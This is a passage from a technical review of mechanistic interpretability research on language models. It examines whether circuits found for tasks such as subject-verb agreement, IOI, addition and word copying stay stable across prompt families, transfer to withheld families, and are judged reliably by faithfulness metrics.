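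Wu and colleagues suggest that each remaining part may perform more functions. Chance could also contribute, because circuits of a given size overlap more when there are fewer active edges to choose from. Wu and colleagues leave open how much of the increase comes from genuine merging, so the experiment isn't good evidence that sparsity solves the problem, but it doesn't rule out a partial benefit.

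### Can there be one circuit for the whole task?

Wu and colleagues argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in more ways than anyone can search, and any new phrasing might use a circuit that the search missed. In their ICML 2026 abstract, they make the stronger claim that finding such a circuit is impossible.

Steering a model by intervening on its circuit is a particular concern. In one case, patching a circuit from one agreement prompt into another was meant to encourage a plural verb, but the model favoured a singular one. An intervention that works on the templates a researcher has tried could therefore fail or backfire on a new one.

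The evidence does not show that covering every template is impossible. A model has a finite number of edges, so some set of edges always covers every template, even if that set is the whole model. Whether a small set would be enough depends on how often new templates bring new circuits, and the agreement prompts suggest that many templates may share a few. A researcher could test this by adding templates one at a time and counting the groups that share a circuit. If the count stops rising after 10 or 20 templates, a small set of circuits may cover most of the task, although an unusual phrasing could still fall outside it. If the count keeps rising, it becomes more plausible that no small set is enough.

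Franco and colleagues, who report similar findings, propose localizing a circuit for each prompt family and using that family's representative circuit for further analysis. This avoids averaging two mechanisms into a circuit that describes neither, and still lets researchers draw conclusions about more than one prompt.

The proposal works best when the prompts form clear groups, as they do in GPT-2 small. In Gemma-2 2B, it isn't obvious which prompts a representative circuit would represent. Each representative circuit also comes from a single prompt, so it needs testing on the rest of its family. Wu and colleagues object that there is no principled way to predict which templates share a circuit. They suggest redefining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit, but then every task has a single circuit by definition, and researchers can no longer test whether it does.

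Franco and colleagues also suggest that prompt families may explain some of the instability that Méloux and colleagues found with EAP-IG. This explanation is plausible for datasets that mix several templates, because differences between families increase the spread of an edge's scores. It is less convincing for subject-verb agreement, where Méloux and colleagues used very simple prompts but the circuits in the two Llama models still varied between bootstrap samples.

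### Why paraphrasing seems to matter less

These results appear to conflict with the average Jaccard index of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing their prompts. If circuits for different templates can share almost no edges, rewording a whole dataset should lower the overlap much further. Several differences between the studies' designs could explain the gap, but the explanations below are inferences that neither study tested.

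The most important difference is probably averaging. Suppose a model uses 10 edges for one template and 10 different edges for another, all equally strong. Circuits from single prompts then share no edges across the two templates, so their Jaccard index is 0. But if a researcher averages the scores over a dataset with equal numbers of prompts from each template, each of the 20 edges keeps half its score and still ranks above the rest. Every such dataset gives the same 20-edge circuit, as does a paraphrased dataset with a similar mix, so the Jaccard index between datasets is 1.

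The studies also covered different tasks. Wu and colleagues found near-zero overlap for subject-verb agreement, a task that Méloux and colleagues left out of the paraphrase test.

How much a paraphrase changes the prompt may also matter. A paraphrase that changes a few words but keeps the names in the same order would leave an ABBA prompt in the ABBA group. Such paraphrases should hardly change the circuit in GPT-2 small, where name order mattered more than wording. That would fit the index of 0.89 for IOI in that model. They should change the circuit more in Pythia-160M, where circuits grouped by wording.

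The averages don't support Wu and colleagues' claim that the earlier study shows paraphrases can yield dramatically different circuits. Even at the lowest average, 0.64, two circuits of equal size share 78 percent of their edges. A direct comparison would average the scores within each template before measuring the overlap.

### Stability as a property of the model

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Alan Sun treats low overlap between circuits as information about the model rather than as an obstacle to naming the circuit for a task. Sun reasons that a model that has learned a general procedure should apply it to every version of a problem, while a model that needs a new procedure for each version will eventually fail on one.

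The definition starts by dividing a task into subtasks. For each subtask, Sun gives every edge e a score,

c(e) = average of [L(model without edge e) − L(full model)]

where L measures performance. The complete set of scores is a "soft circuit", which requires no cutoff. Sun compares the soft circuits of two subtasks using Spearman's rank correlation. The stability of a model for one way of dividing the task is the average correlation between two subtasks drawn at random, with common subtasks drawn more often than rare ones. If the researcher considers several ways of dividing the task, the lowest average counts, and the model is ε-circuit stable if this value exceeds ε.

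Under this definition, a rare subtask can have a completely different circuit without lowering the stability much. The two draws can also pick the same subtask, which always gives a correlation of 1. With five equally common subtasks whose circuits correlate at 0.5, the stability is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

### Addition, Boolean expressions and sports

In the first of three case studies, Sun divided two-number addition into 64 subtasks, with between one and eight digits in each number, and computed a soft circuit for each in Gemma-2-2b. When Sun linked subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6, they formed roughly five families:

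- both numbers have the same number of digits
- their lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

The number of families depends on the cutoff. At 0.4 all the subtasks belong to one family, and as the cutoff approaches 1 each subtask becomes its own family. However, another method that arranges the soft circuits by similarity without a cutoff produced the same groups.

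For addition problems, the model had different soft circuits depending on whether the longer number came first, and it tended to be more accurate when the longer number did. In some cases, swapping the lengths of the two numbers changed the accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. Within a family, accuracy declined smoothly as the problems got longer. Sun concludes that the model has not fully learned that addition is commutative.

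The second case study tested phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on evaluating expressions made of "True", "False" and logical operators. If the only operator is "not", adding parentheses never changes the answer, so a model that has learned the rules should process expressions the same way with or without them. When Sun added parentheses, phi-1.5 used significantly different soft circuits and its accuracy fell by 40 percent.

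With both "not" and "and", parentheses can change the answer, so a different circuit may be appropriate. The soft circuits again differed significantly, but accuracy stayed fairly stable. Sun therefore doesn't consider more stability always better. Circuit differences accompanied a failure in only one of the two cases, which also limits what stability can predict. The researcher needs to know in advance which subtasks should share a procedure.

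In the third case study, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B judged whether statements about sports were plausible, such as a claim that a footballer had scored a touchdown. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, significantly increased both accuracy and circuit stability. But Sun divided the prompts into five parts at random, and acknowledges that these are not true subtasks and that the test in a sense measures variance. Chain-of-thought prompting may therefore have made the edge scores less noisy without making the model reason more consistently across different kinds of question.

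Comparing subtasks in this way is very close to the resampling test that Méloux and colleagues used, but they treat disagreement between samples largely as a statistical problem with the search. A low correlation between subtasks reflects the model rather than the search only if searches on fresh samples of the same subtask agree much better.

Sun argues, as do Wu and colleagues, that one circuit for a task is preferable to several because a single procedure is more compact. The case studies are consistent with this for addition and for "not", but they show a correlation between circuits and accuracy, not that separate circuits cause the errors. Sun describes the range of tasks and models as fairly limited.

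### Head sets in chain-of-thought reasoning

Most of the evidence on prompt families comes from tasks with a one-word answer. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, studied Qwen2.5-0.5B's longer answers to 32 mathematical word problems. They tested whether activations from one problem help with another, but did not compare circuits between families.

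They ran each problem once with a chain-of-thought prompt and once with a prompt for a direct answer. They then took the output of an attention head at one token of the written reasoning and patched it into the direct-answer run, just after the words "The answer is". They repeated this for every head and token, and found that single heads had little effect. They also grouped the tokens by part of speech, selected the three most effective heads for each group, and patched all the selected heads together.

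Patching the combined set moved the model's predictions towards those it makes with chain-of-thought prompting. Activations from a different, randomly chosen problem had a weaker effect in the same direction, and random activations had no such effect. The heads therefore seem to carry some information that is shared across problems and some that is specific to one problem.

Dura and colleagues also used the other problems' activations and the random activations to select sets of heads, then set the output of each selected set to zero. The table gives the number of problems out of 32 that the model still solved. For the last column, the prompt was only a bare equation such as "14 + 312 =".

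| Heads removed | Chain of thought | Direct answer | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 10 | 11 |
| Selected with activations from the same problem | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Selected with activations from another problem | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Selected with random activations | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Chosen at random | 12 | 5 | 11 |

Removing heads selected with another problem's activations harmed chain-of-thought answers nearly as much as removing those selected with the same problem's activations. But removing heads selected with random activations did almost as much harm, and a difference of a few problems out of 32 could be due to chance. Dura and colleagues note that random activations may select heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. The contrast between real and random activations was clearer when they selected heads by their effect on the model's preference for the right answer, instead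 of on all its predictions. The model then solved two chain-of-thought problems when heads selected with either kind of real activation were removed, compared with nine when heads selected with random activations were removed.

The targeted sets also reduced accuracy on bare equations, so they are not specific to written reasoning. Dura and colleagues leave open whether another selection rule would return the same heads. Their problems fall into groups by arithmetic operation, so a researcher could test for differences between families by comparing the heads selected for addition and subtraction. This would take many more than 32 problems.

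## How a circuit performs on a family left out of discovery

In the transfer test described earlier, a researcher finds a circuit using all families but one, then runs it unchanged on the family left out. The score is hard to interpret alone, so the researcher compares it with the same circuit's score on fresh prompts from the included families, and with the scores of a circuit found on the left-out family and a random circuit of equal size.

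Suppose the researcher withholds word problems from the search for addition circuits and gets these invented scores. Every circuit has 100 edges.

| Circuit | Tested on | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Found on the other four families | Fresh prompts from those four families | 0.85 |
| Found on the other four families | Word problems | 0.60 |
| Found on word problems | Word problems | 0.88 |
| Random edges | Word problems | 0.05 |

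The circuit does worse on word problems, dropping from 0.85 to 0.60, but the cause isn't clear from that drop alone. Since 100 edges are enough to reach 0.88 on word problems, the gap between 0.88 and 0.60 comes from choosing the edges without seeing any word problems.

A circuit of 100 random edges scores only 0.05, so the choice of edges accounts for nearly all of the 0.60. The chosen edges gain 0.55 over random ones and the word problems' own circuit gains 0.83, so about two thirds of the possible gain carried over. If random edges had scored 0.50, the same 0.60 would mean that very little had carried over.

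The word problems' own circuit should come from as many search prompts as the circuit it is compared with, or it will be noisier. Those prompts should also differ from the ones used for the test. Random circuits vary, so the researcher should draw many of them. They are also easy to outperform, because random edges rarely form a complete path from the input to the output.

### Copying common and rare words

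Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a transfer test on 75 circuits, grouping the prompts by word frequency. The task is to continue a repeated sequence. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again, after which the model should produce the target. In the corrupted prompt, other random words replace the repeated five.

In four of the five conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band. The four bands are centred on frequencies from about 2 to 100 occurrences per million in the training text. Each has 703 lowercase words, with the same mix of word lengths. The fifth condition, a control, draws on all four bands and favours common words, as ordinary text does. Bayat Makou and colleagues drew three separate sets of prompts for each condition and ran ACDC on every set in five models from Pythia, a series of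 open language models trained on the same public text.

In the table below, accuracy is the percentage of test prompts on which the circuit's top prediction is the target word.

| Model | Jaccard index, same condition | Jaccard index, different conditions | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42 | 39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92 | 90 |
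| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96 | 95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93 | 90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88 | 86 |

(Pythia-70M does badly because the full model also gets only about half the prompts right. The other four models get at least 93 percent right in every condition.)

Word frequency affects which edges ACDC keeps. The gap between the two overlap columns is small, but its confidence interval excludes zero in every model. Yet circuits from different conditions hardly differ in accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization because the circuits look specialized for common or rare words but don't behave that way.

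Most of the structural variation is unrelated to word frequency. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 percent of the edges found for a condition appeared in all three draws. Circuits tested on prompts from another draw of the same condition averaged 99 to 102 percent of their accuracy on their own draw, depending on the model. Some of the variation is probably sampling noise, because ACDC used 256 prompts in the two smallest models but only 64 in the largest. Because of this difference, we also cannot safely conclude from the table that circuits become less stable as models grow.

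To find what the circuits share, Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how many of the five conditions selected each edge. The edges selected in all five retained 71 percent of the full circuits' accuracy in Pythia-70M, but only 14 percent in Pythia-1.4B. Including every edge selected in at least three conditions closed at least 99 percent of the remaining gap in the four larger models. These results do not test the shared edges on a withheld family, because the band used for testing was one of the five conditions that determined which edges counted as shared. A stricter test would choose the shared edges using only the other four conditions.

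Bayat Makou and colleagues also added what they call band-specific edges to the edges common to all conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on the band the edges came from and by 73 on the others, while random edges added about one point. The band-specific edges seem to include some shared by several bands, which one would expect to help on all of them. The 76-point gain equals the whole gap between the common edges and the full circuit, yet another analysis found that edges selected in only one condition add almost nothing.

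### Losses that the average hides

Circuits found on rarer words transferred to common words better than the other way around. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer frequency bands reached 92.1 percent on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands reached 71.7 percent on the rarer ones.

Circuits found on common words scored 11 points lower on the rarer bands' prompts than those bands' own circuits, which averaged 82.9 percent. The gap was about 9 points in Pythia-1B and 4 in the 160M and 410M models. Circuits found on rare words did about as well on common words as the common words' own circuits. The average difference of two or three points in the table combines both directions, so it understates the substantial loss from common to rare words.

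Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size. They used one ACDC threshold per model, which gave the rarer bands' circuits about a fifth more edges in Pythia-1.4B. The bigger circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller ones and so transfer well. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require equal-sized circuits from each band.

The average advantage on a circuit's own condition was 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points and was statistically significant in all five models. The test had an estimated 80 percent chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. This calculation treats the 15 comparisons in each model as independent, although they share circuits and prompts, so the test may be less sensitive than estimated.

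They suspect that this small advantage is an artifact of filling the removed edges with activations from corrupted prompts, but their evidence is weak. The advantage disappears when they set the removed edges to zero, but this damages the three largest models so badly that the added edges raise accuracy by less than half a point on any band, which leaves almost nothing to compare. When they use average activations instead, the advantage is no longer statistically significant, but it grows to between 5 and 7 points in the three largest models.

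### Swapped activations

Two circuits with the same accuracy could reach their answers differently, so Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped activations between bands in the full model. For example, they ran the model on a prompt with rare words and on one with common words, then copied the residual stream at the last token from the first run into the second. If both bands represent the answer in the same form, the second run should predict the first prompt's target.

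In the four larger models, swaps transferred the answer in at least 94 percent of cases for every pair of bands. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. Swaps in the first three layers never transferred the answer, so the test result does depend on where the information is.

These figures come from the layer where swapping worked best, which was at or near the end of the network in most of the models. By that layer, the model's prediction is largely fixed. The result shows that the bands share a format for the finished answer, but it is weaker evidence about whether the earlier steps were the same.

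Bayat Makou and colleagues did find one difference, which was that the model's prediction settled in later layers for rare words than for common ones. This delay was larger in the bigger models, and they don't know what causes it. So circuits can be interchangeable in accuracy even though the model's processing still depends somewhat on the input.

### A control with two known mechanisms

A transfer test that finds no difference may be unable to detect one. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt indicates which rule applies. Under one rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of a given token and copy the token that followed it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it memorized during training.

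Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, removing the attention heads in the upper three layers damaged copying but not recall from the table, and removing the MLP blocks in those layers damaged recall but not copying. These tests were done before any search for circuits, so the two rules were already known to use different parts of these six models.

| Comparison | Jaccard index | Accuracy |
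|---|---|---|
| Same rule, different draws | 0.79 | About 100 percent |
| Different rules | 0.21 | 58 percent |

Circuits of these sizes would have an index of about 0.14 by chance. The scoring compares the right answer with the answer under the other rule, so guessing would score 50 percent. A circuit for one rule scored barely above that on the other rule, and edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

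The control shows that the method can detect a complete change of mechanism, but not how it would perform on two problem families that share all but one step, which is probably the more common case in a pretrained model.

### The same test on subject-verb agreement

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated part of the study with prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", where the model must prefer "are" to "is". One noun is always singular and the other plural, so agreeing with the nearest noun gives the wrong verb. The main comparison used three frequency bands with matched word lengths.

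Circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated draws of one band. They were 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points more accurate on their own band than on the others, and only the difference in Pythia-410M remained significant after correcting for testing five models. Edges selected in at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all of the accuracy, this time in every model.

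Circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger here, and in four of the five models transfer was better from common to rare nouns. The direction of the asymmetry in the copying task is therefore not a general rule about rare words. Researchers with several families should test transfer in both directions.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

A transfer score also depends on how the evaluation runs the circuit. Suppose an MLP block in the addition model sends its output to 60 later components, and the circuit includes only one of those edges. In edge-level evaluation, the component on that edge receives the block's clean output and the other 59 receive the corrupted one. In source-level evaluation, all 60 receive the clean output because the block counts as part of the circuit.

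Source-level evaluation lets information pass through edges the search never selected. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect on the edges common to all five conditions of the copying task. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy with these edges was 12 percent when evaluated at edge level and about 97 percent at source level, an inflation of 85 percentage points. In Pythia-70M, the inflation was 22 points.

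These large figures come from a deliberately incomplete circuit. A full circuit that already reaches 88 percent can't gain more than 12 points. But a circuit tested on a withheld family may well be incomplete, and source-level evaluation is most misleading for incomplete circuits. If word problems need an edge from the MLP block to an attention head that equations don't use, a source-level test includes that edge anyway, so a circuit found on equations appears to transfer to word problems.

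When a circuit lists components but not edges, source-level evaluation may be the only option. The claim should then be that these components are sufficient with all their outgoing connections intact. A random baseline should be evaluated the same way, because random edges also benefit from the extra connections.

Token positions raise a similar problem. In the Pythia study, ACDC keeps or removes an edge at every position at once. If one problem family uses an edge at the third word and another uses it at the tenth, a circuit found on the first family includes the edge at both positions. Bayat Makou and colleagues acknowledge that this can make transfer look better than it would if each position were decided separately. Their prompts all have the same layout, which limits the effect, but equations and word problems have different layouts.

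### From rare words to new problem types

Switching from common to rare words is a mild change compared with switching to a new type of problem, because every copying prompt has the same length, layout and rule. Good transfer from common to rare words is therefore weak evidence that a circuit will transfer from equations to word problems. A change of wording may matter far more than word frequency, since Wu and colleagues' agreement circuits for two groups of templates shared almost no edges.

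In one further experiment, run only on Pythia-160M, Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the layout by removing the ten words between the two copies of the sequence.

| Circuit found on | Accuracy on short prompts | Accuracy on standard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 82.7 percent | 80.4 percent |
| Standard prompts | 88.9 percent | 92.4 percent |

The reported transfer is 96.7 percent, which is the circuits' average accuracy on each other's prompt layout divided by their average accuracy on their own. But on standard prompts, the short-prompt circuit scored 12 points below the standard circuit. The standard circuit outperformed the short-prompt circuit on short prompts, which offset most of that loss in the average.

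The Pythia study also differs from a leave-one-family-out test, because it found each circuit on a single band or on the mixed control and then ran it on the other conditions. None of the studies described here withholds each problem family in turn, searches for circuits on the remaining families together, and tests the resulting circuits on a large scale. How well circuits transfer to new problem types is therefore still largely unknown.

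### IOI prompts that should defeat the circuit

The earlier paper *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) tested a frozen circuit on a harder change. It used the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand in GPT-2 small. According to the accepted explanation, this circuit finds the name that occurs twice, suppresses it, and outputs the other name. The paper tested it on prompts where this procedure should fail. In one variant, John and Mary go to the store, and the words "Mary was happy" are added before John gives someone a drink, so both names occur twice. In another, "Mary" occurs three times.

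They defined faithfulness as the circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's. They then searched for a new circuit for each variant.

| Occurrences of the right name | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness of original circuit | New circuit | Faithfulness of new circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 | | |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 | 1.62 | 0.77 |
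| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 | 0.97 | 0.79 |

The original circuit still gave the right name a higher logit, and by a wider margin than the full model did. With three occurrences, its logit difference was 2.6 times the model's. A researcher who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the circuit generalizes perfectly.

Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the way they ran the circuit. Wang and colleagues had defined it by token position, and the only name that feeds its duplicate-detecting heads is the second "John". The original prompts contained no second "Mary", so the circuit has no path for one. Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore removes the evidence that "Mary" is also repeated. The circuit then suppresses "John" every time, which happens to be correct. In the full model, some of the same heads split their attention between the two repeated names, and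 the model is less certain. Nainani and colleagues call this artifact S2 Hacking, after their label for the second "John".

Both new circuits kept all 26 heads and all 110 edges of the original. One added 10 edges for the second "Mary", and the other added those plus 10 more for the third, so their edge sets have Jaccard indices of 0.92 and 0.85 with the original. Nainani and colleagues started by adding paths to the old circuit, so some overlap was built in, but they also measured the effects of the model's other heads and found none important enough to add.

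They conclude that the circuit generalizes well. This is fair for the components, because the same heads matter in all three kinds of prompt. But the frozen circuit misrepresented the model's behaviour on both variants, and its high overlap with the new circuits did not reveal this. Ten missing edges were enough to remove the competition between the two names.

For a withheld family, it matters how far faithfulness is from the perfect score of 1 and whether it is above or below. A score of 1.29 is a miss, just as 0.71 would be. Averaging across families can hide such misses, since 1.29 and 0.71 average to 1.

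### Prompts on which a circuit fails

A family's average score can also hide failures on some of its prompts. The addition circuit's 0.60 on word problems could mean that it reproduces 60 percent of the behaviour on every prompt, or that it scores 0.90 on two thirds of the prompts and zero on the rest. The second case would suggest that the family contains two kinds of problem, and the researcher could look for what the prompts that scored zero have in common.

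In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso looked for the prompts on which a circuit's output differs most from the full model's. One of their tasks is to complete the documentation of a Python function by naming its next parameter. In the worst case they list, the documentation has already covered "context" and "user", and the next parameter is "tag". The full model correctly predicts "tag". The circuit's top prediction is "result", another parameter of the same function, and "tag" is not among its top three.

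This was an ordinary prompt for the task, in the usual format, so errors of this kind can also occur on the families used for discovery. The researcher should therefore also inspect the prompts from those families on which the circuit performs worst. Otherwise, a failure on the withheld family might look like a problem with transfer when the circuit has the same weakness on the discovery families too.

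In the Pythia study, Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether failures depended on the word-frequency band. In the four larger models, two circuits were either both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 percent of prompts, and this happened at least as often for circuits from different bands as for circuits from the same band. The individual errors therefore gave no sign that circuits specialize by word frequency.

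### Withholding whole tasks

Studies that locate other kinds of internal structure have withheld more varied material. In *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026) asked whether particular sites in models distinguish knowledge questions from reasoning questions. They trained classifiers on activations rather than looking for circuits, so their results concern what information is present at a site, not whether the model uses it.

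The experiment used eight school and university subjects that mainly test knowledge, such as anatomy and world history, and eight that mainly test reasoning, such as formal logic and abstract algebra. A classifier learned to tell the two groups apart from some of the subjects, then labeled questions from subjects it had not seen. In five models with 7 to 31 billion parameters, it scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5.

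A classifier that saw only the text of the questions did nearly as well, so this score is weak evidence of transfer. Access to the activations improved the score by 0.02 to 0.07, which was not statistically significant. The layer and type of activation that best separated the groups also varied between task collections. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad found no reusable site for the distinction, although they say their test could have missed a moderate effect.

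Two parts of their design would also suit circuit studies:

- They treated the subject, not the question, as the unit to withhold. When they divided the subjects into two arbitrary groups, a classifier that had seen questions from every subject still found a significant difference between the groups. A classifier tested on new subjects did not. A random split of the addition prompts has the same weakness.
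- They chose the best site using all the subjects, including those withheld from the classifier. To correct for this, they relabelled the subjects in all 12,870 possible ways and repeated the choice of site each time. This would work for circuits too, given enough problem families. With only five, it is simpler to keep the withheld family out of the choice, as in the earlier dialogue example.

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) come closer to a causal test in *On Emergent Social World Models*, which studies theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe or want. Using each of four sets of short stories, they selected up to 1 percent of a model's units (single entries in the layers' output vectors) that responded differently to stories that require this ability than to stories that don't. They then set those units to zero and tested the model on other datasets.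 This shows whether the units are necessary for those datasets, whereas running a frozen circuit shows whether its edges are sufficient.

Removing the selected units reduced accuracy more than removing an equal number of unresponsive ones, on average across 20 models and all the ways of selecting units. The loss appeared on other theory-of-mind tests and on tests of implied meaning, such as irony. But the units selected using different story sets were in different layers, and when Tsvilodub and colleagues analysed the sets separately, only two clearly produced the predicted effect. One consists mainly of stories about false beliefs and the other of stories about economic games.

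Tsvilodub and colleagues set aside a tenth of the stories about moral intent and selected units using the rest. In at least nine of ten such splits, these units also distinguished the two kinds of story in the withheld tenth. Despite this success within one family, removing the units selected on moral stories did not have the expected effect on other tests.

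## Whether the faithfulness score can tell good circuits from bad

Two searches can return different edges but produce circuits that score about the same, as with Bayat Makou and colleagues' interchangeable Pythia circuits. If a bad circuit can score as well as a good one, equal scores don't show that two circuits are equally good or do the same work. And if the score changes with small details of the test, a drop on a withheld problem family may come from the test rather than the circuit.

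### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the IOI circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, changing only the test method. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole attention heads outside the circuit, using average activations. They then divided the circuit's average logit difference by the full model's and reported 87 percent.

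| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Replace activations with those from a single prompt instead of an average | Lower, but not significantly so when ablating edges |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Compute the average activations over more prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average the percentages | Substantially higher |
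| Use prompts in BABA order instead of ABBA order | Higher |

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, so ablating edges at those positions comes closest to testing their claim. In that test, the median score was well over 100 percent, so the circuit typically favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. In the Pythia study, testing whole components let circuits use connections they didn't include, which raised their accuracy. But on IOI, the component-level test gave the lower score, so testing whole components doesn't always raise a circuit's score.

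Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation test, and each of the seven earlier studies they reviewed combined them differently. One choice is whether to run the clean prompt and corrupt everything outside the circuit, or to run the corrupted prompt and restore clean activations inside it. Both test whether the circuit is sufficient, but in the second, clean information can also leave the circuit through edges that don't belong to it.

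### The right circuit depends on the ablation

These disagreements would matter less if one test were correct. Miller and colleagues looked for a correct answer in models whose computation they knew, and found that the correct answer also depended on the ablation.

The models came from Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One program reads a string of characters and outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". Its attention head uses each character's position, which it receives through an edge from the input. The positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the edge's value with its value on another prompt preserves this information, and the edge appears unnecessary. Setting the value to zero destroys the information, which makes the edge appear essential.

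Conmy and colleagues had used this model to judge three search methods. Their reference circuit contained the edges needed under zero ablation, but all three methods searched by swapping in activations from other prompts, and none fully recovered the reference. Miller and colleagues changed the reference to the edges needed under such swaps and made all three methods work on edges. Each method then recovered the reference perfectly.

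Both reference circuits are valid. The larger one includes everything the program needs to run, while the smaller one includes only the parts whose output varies between prompts. The same choice arises on IOI. Zero ablation also tests for the parts that lead the model to produce a name at all, whereas averaging over similar prompts preserves that information and tests only the choice between names. Searches that use different ablations therefore test for different things, and low overlap between their circuits is not in itself a sign of unstable localization.

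### Prompts with extreme scores

The IOI circuit's score also varied widely between prompts, even under the same test. Scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They worry that very high and very low scores may cancel out, and they recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average.

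Wu and colleagues offer a less worrying explanation for the most extreme values. Faithfulness divides by the full model's effect (its change from corrupted to clean behaviour), which is tiny on some prompts. If a circuit misses that effect by 0.5, the error is 10 percent on a prompt where the effect is 5 but 250 percent on one where it is 0.2, even though the circuit is equally close to the model on both.

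Another possible explanation for the extreme values is that a circuit found by averaging over many prompts suits some of them better than others. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit on each prompt, keeping the target size the same, but the extreme values remained. For one subject-verb agreement template in GPT-2 small, the error was low on most prompts but reached 2,000 percent on one.

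Prompts on which the model's effect was smaller tended to have higher percentage errors but lower absolute errors. The largest percentage errors therefore came mostly from prompts on which the model's behaviour hardly changed. The same pattern held for IOI and Greater-Than, and in Pythia-160M.

Scores on single prompts can also get worse as a circuit grows. On the prompt with the 2,000 percent error, a 31-edge circuit had an error of 27 percent, but at some larger sizes the error rose to about 8,000 percent. Wu and colleagues therefore also used a stricter measure, the worst error at a given circuit size or any larger one. This measure made the relation between error and effect easier to see.

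A small denominator is only part of the explanation. On prompts with a weak effect, a circuit of a given size also leaves out a larger share of that effect. Wu and colleagues call the cause selective contribution scaling. It is the pattern described earlier, in which the scores of important edges grow with the effect much more than those of minor edges. In this invented example, the contributions simply add up, which is only roughly true of a real model:

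| | Strong effect | Weak effect |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the edges in the circuit | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Contribution of all other edges | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Full model's effect | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Faithfulness | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The circuit's absolute error is 0.5 on the first prompt and 0.4 on the second, but its percentage error is five times as large on the second because the minor edges account for half of a much weaker effect.

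Wu and colleagues consider this variation largely benign. Their view is convincing for errors of thousands of percent, but it doesn't establish that the variation is benign for the hand-found IOI circuit, which they did not test. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI is about 3.5, so a spread of 50 percentage points corresponds to a substantial difference of about 1.75. Small absolute errors can matter too. If the right name's logit is only 0.2 higher than the wrong name's in the full model, an error of 0.5 can make the wrong name's logit higher in the circuit.

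BABA prompts may also score higher because a single circuit fits one name order better than the other. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses partly different circuits for the two orders.

### Averaging without hiding errors

Suppose the model's effect is 5 on one prompt and 0.2 on another, and a circuit reaches 4.5 on the first and 0.7 on the second. Dividing the circuit's effect by the model's on each prompt gives faithfulness scores of 0.9 and 3.5, which average 2.2. Adding up the effects before dividing gives 5.2/5.2, or 1. The circuit looks very poor by the first method and flawless by the second, although its effect differs from the model's by 0.5 on each prompt.

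Wu and colleagues prefer to add up the effects first, as Wang and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues did. This matches how a search averages edge scores across prompts before selecting edges, and it keeps prompts with tiny effects from dominating the result. The drawback, which concerned Miller and colleagues, is that errors in opposite directions cancel. A researcher can address this simply by adding up the absolute errors, dividing by the total effect, and reporting the result alongside faithfulness. In this example the error is (0.5 + 0.5)/5.2, or 19 percent.

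### When the more faithful circuit does worse

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a higher score identifies the better of two circuits. It used 14 tasks, each with a reference circuit. Ten came from InterpBench, a benchmark of small transformers built to perform a known computation. For the other four (IOI, Greater-Than, Python docstring completion and acronym completion), earlier researchers had found circuits in pretrained models.

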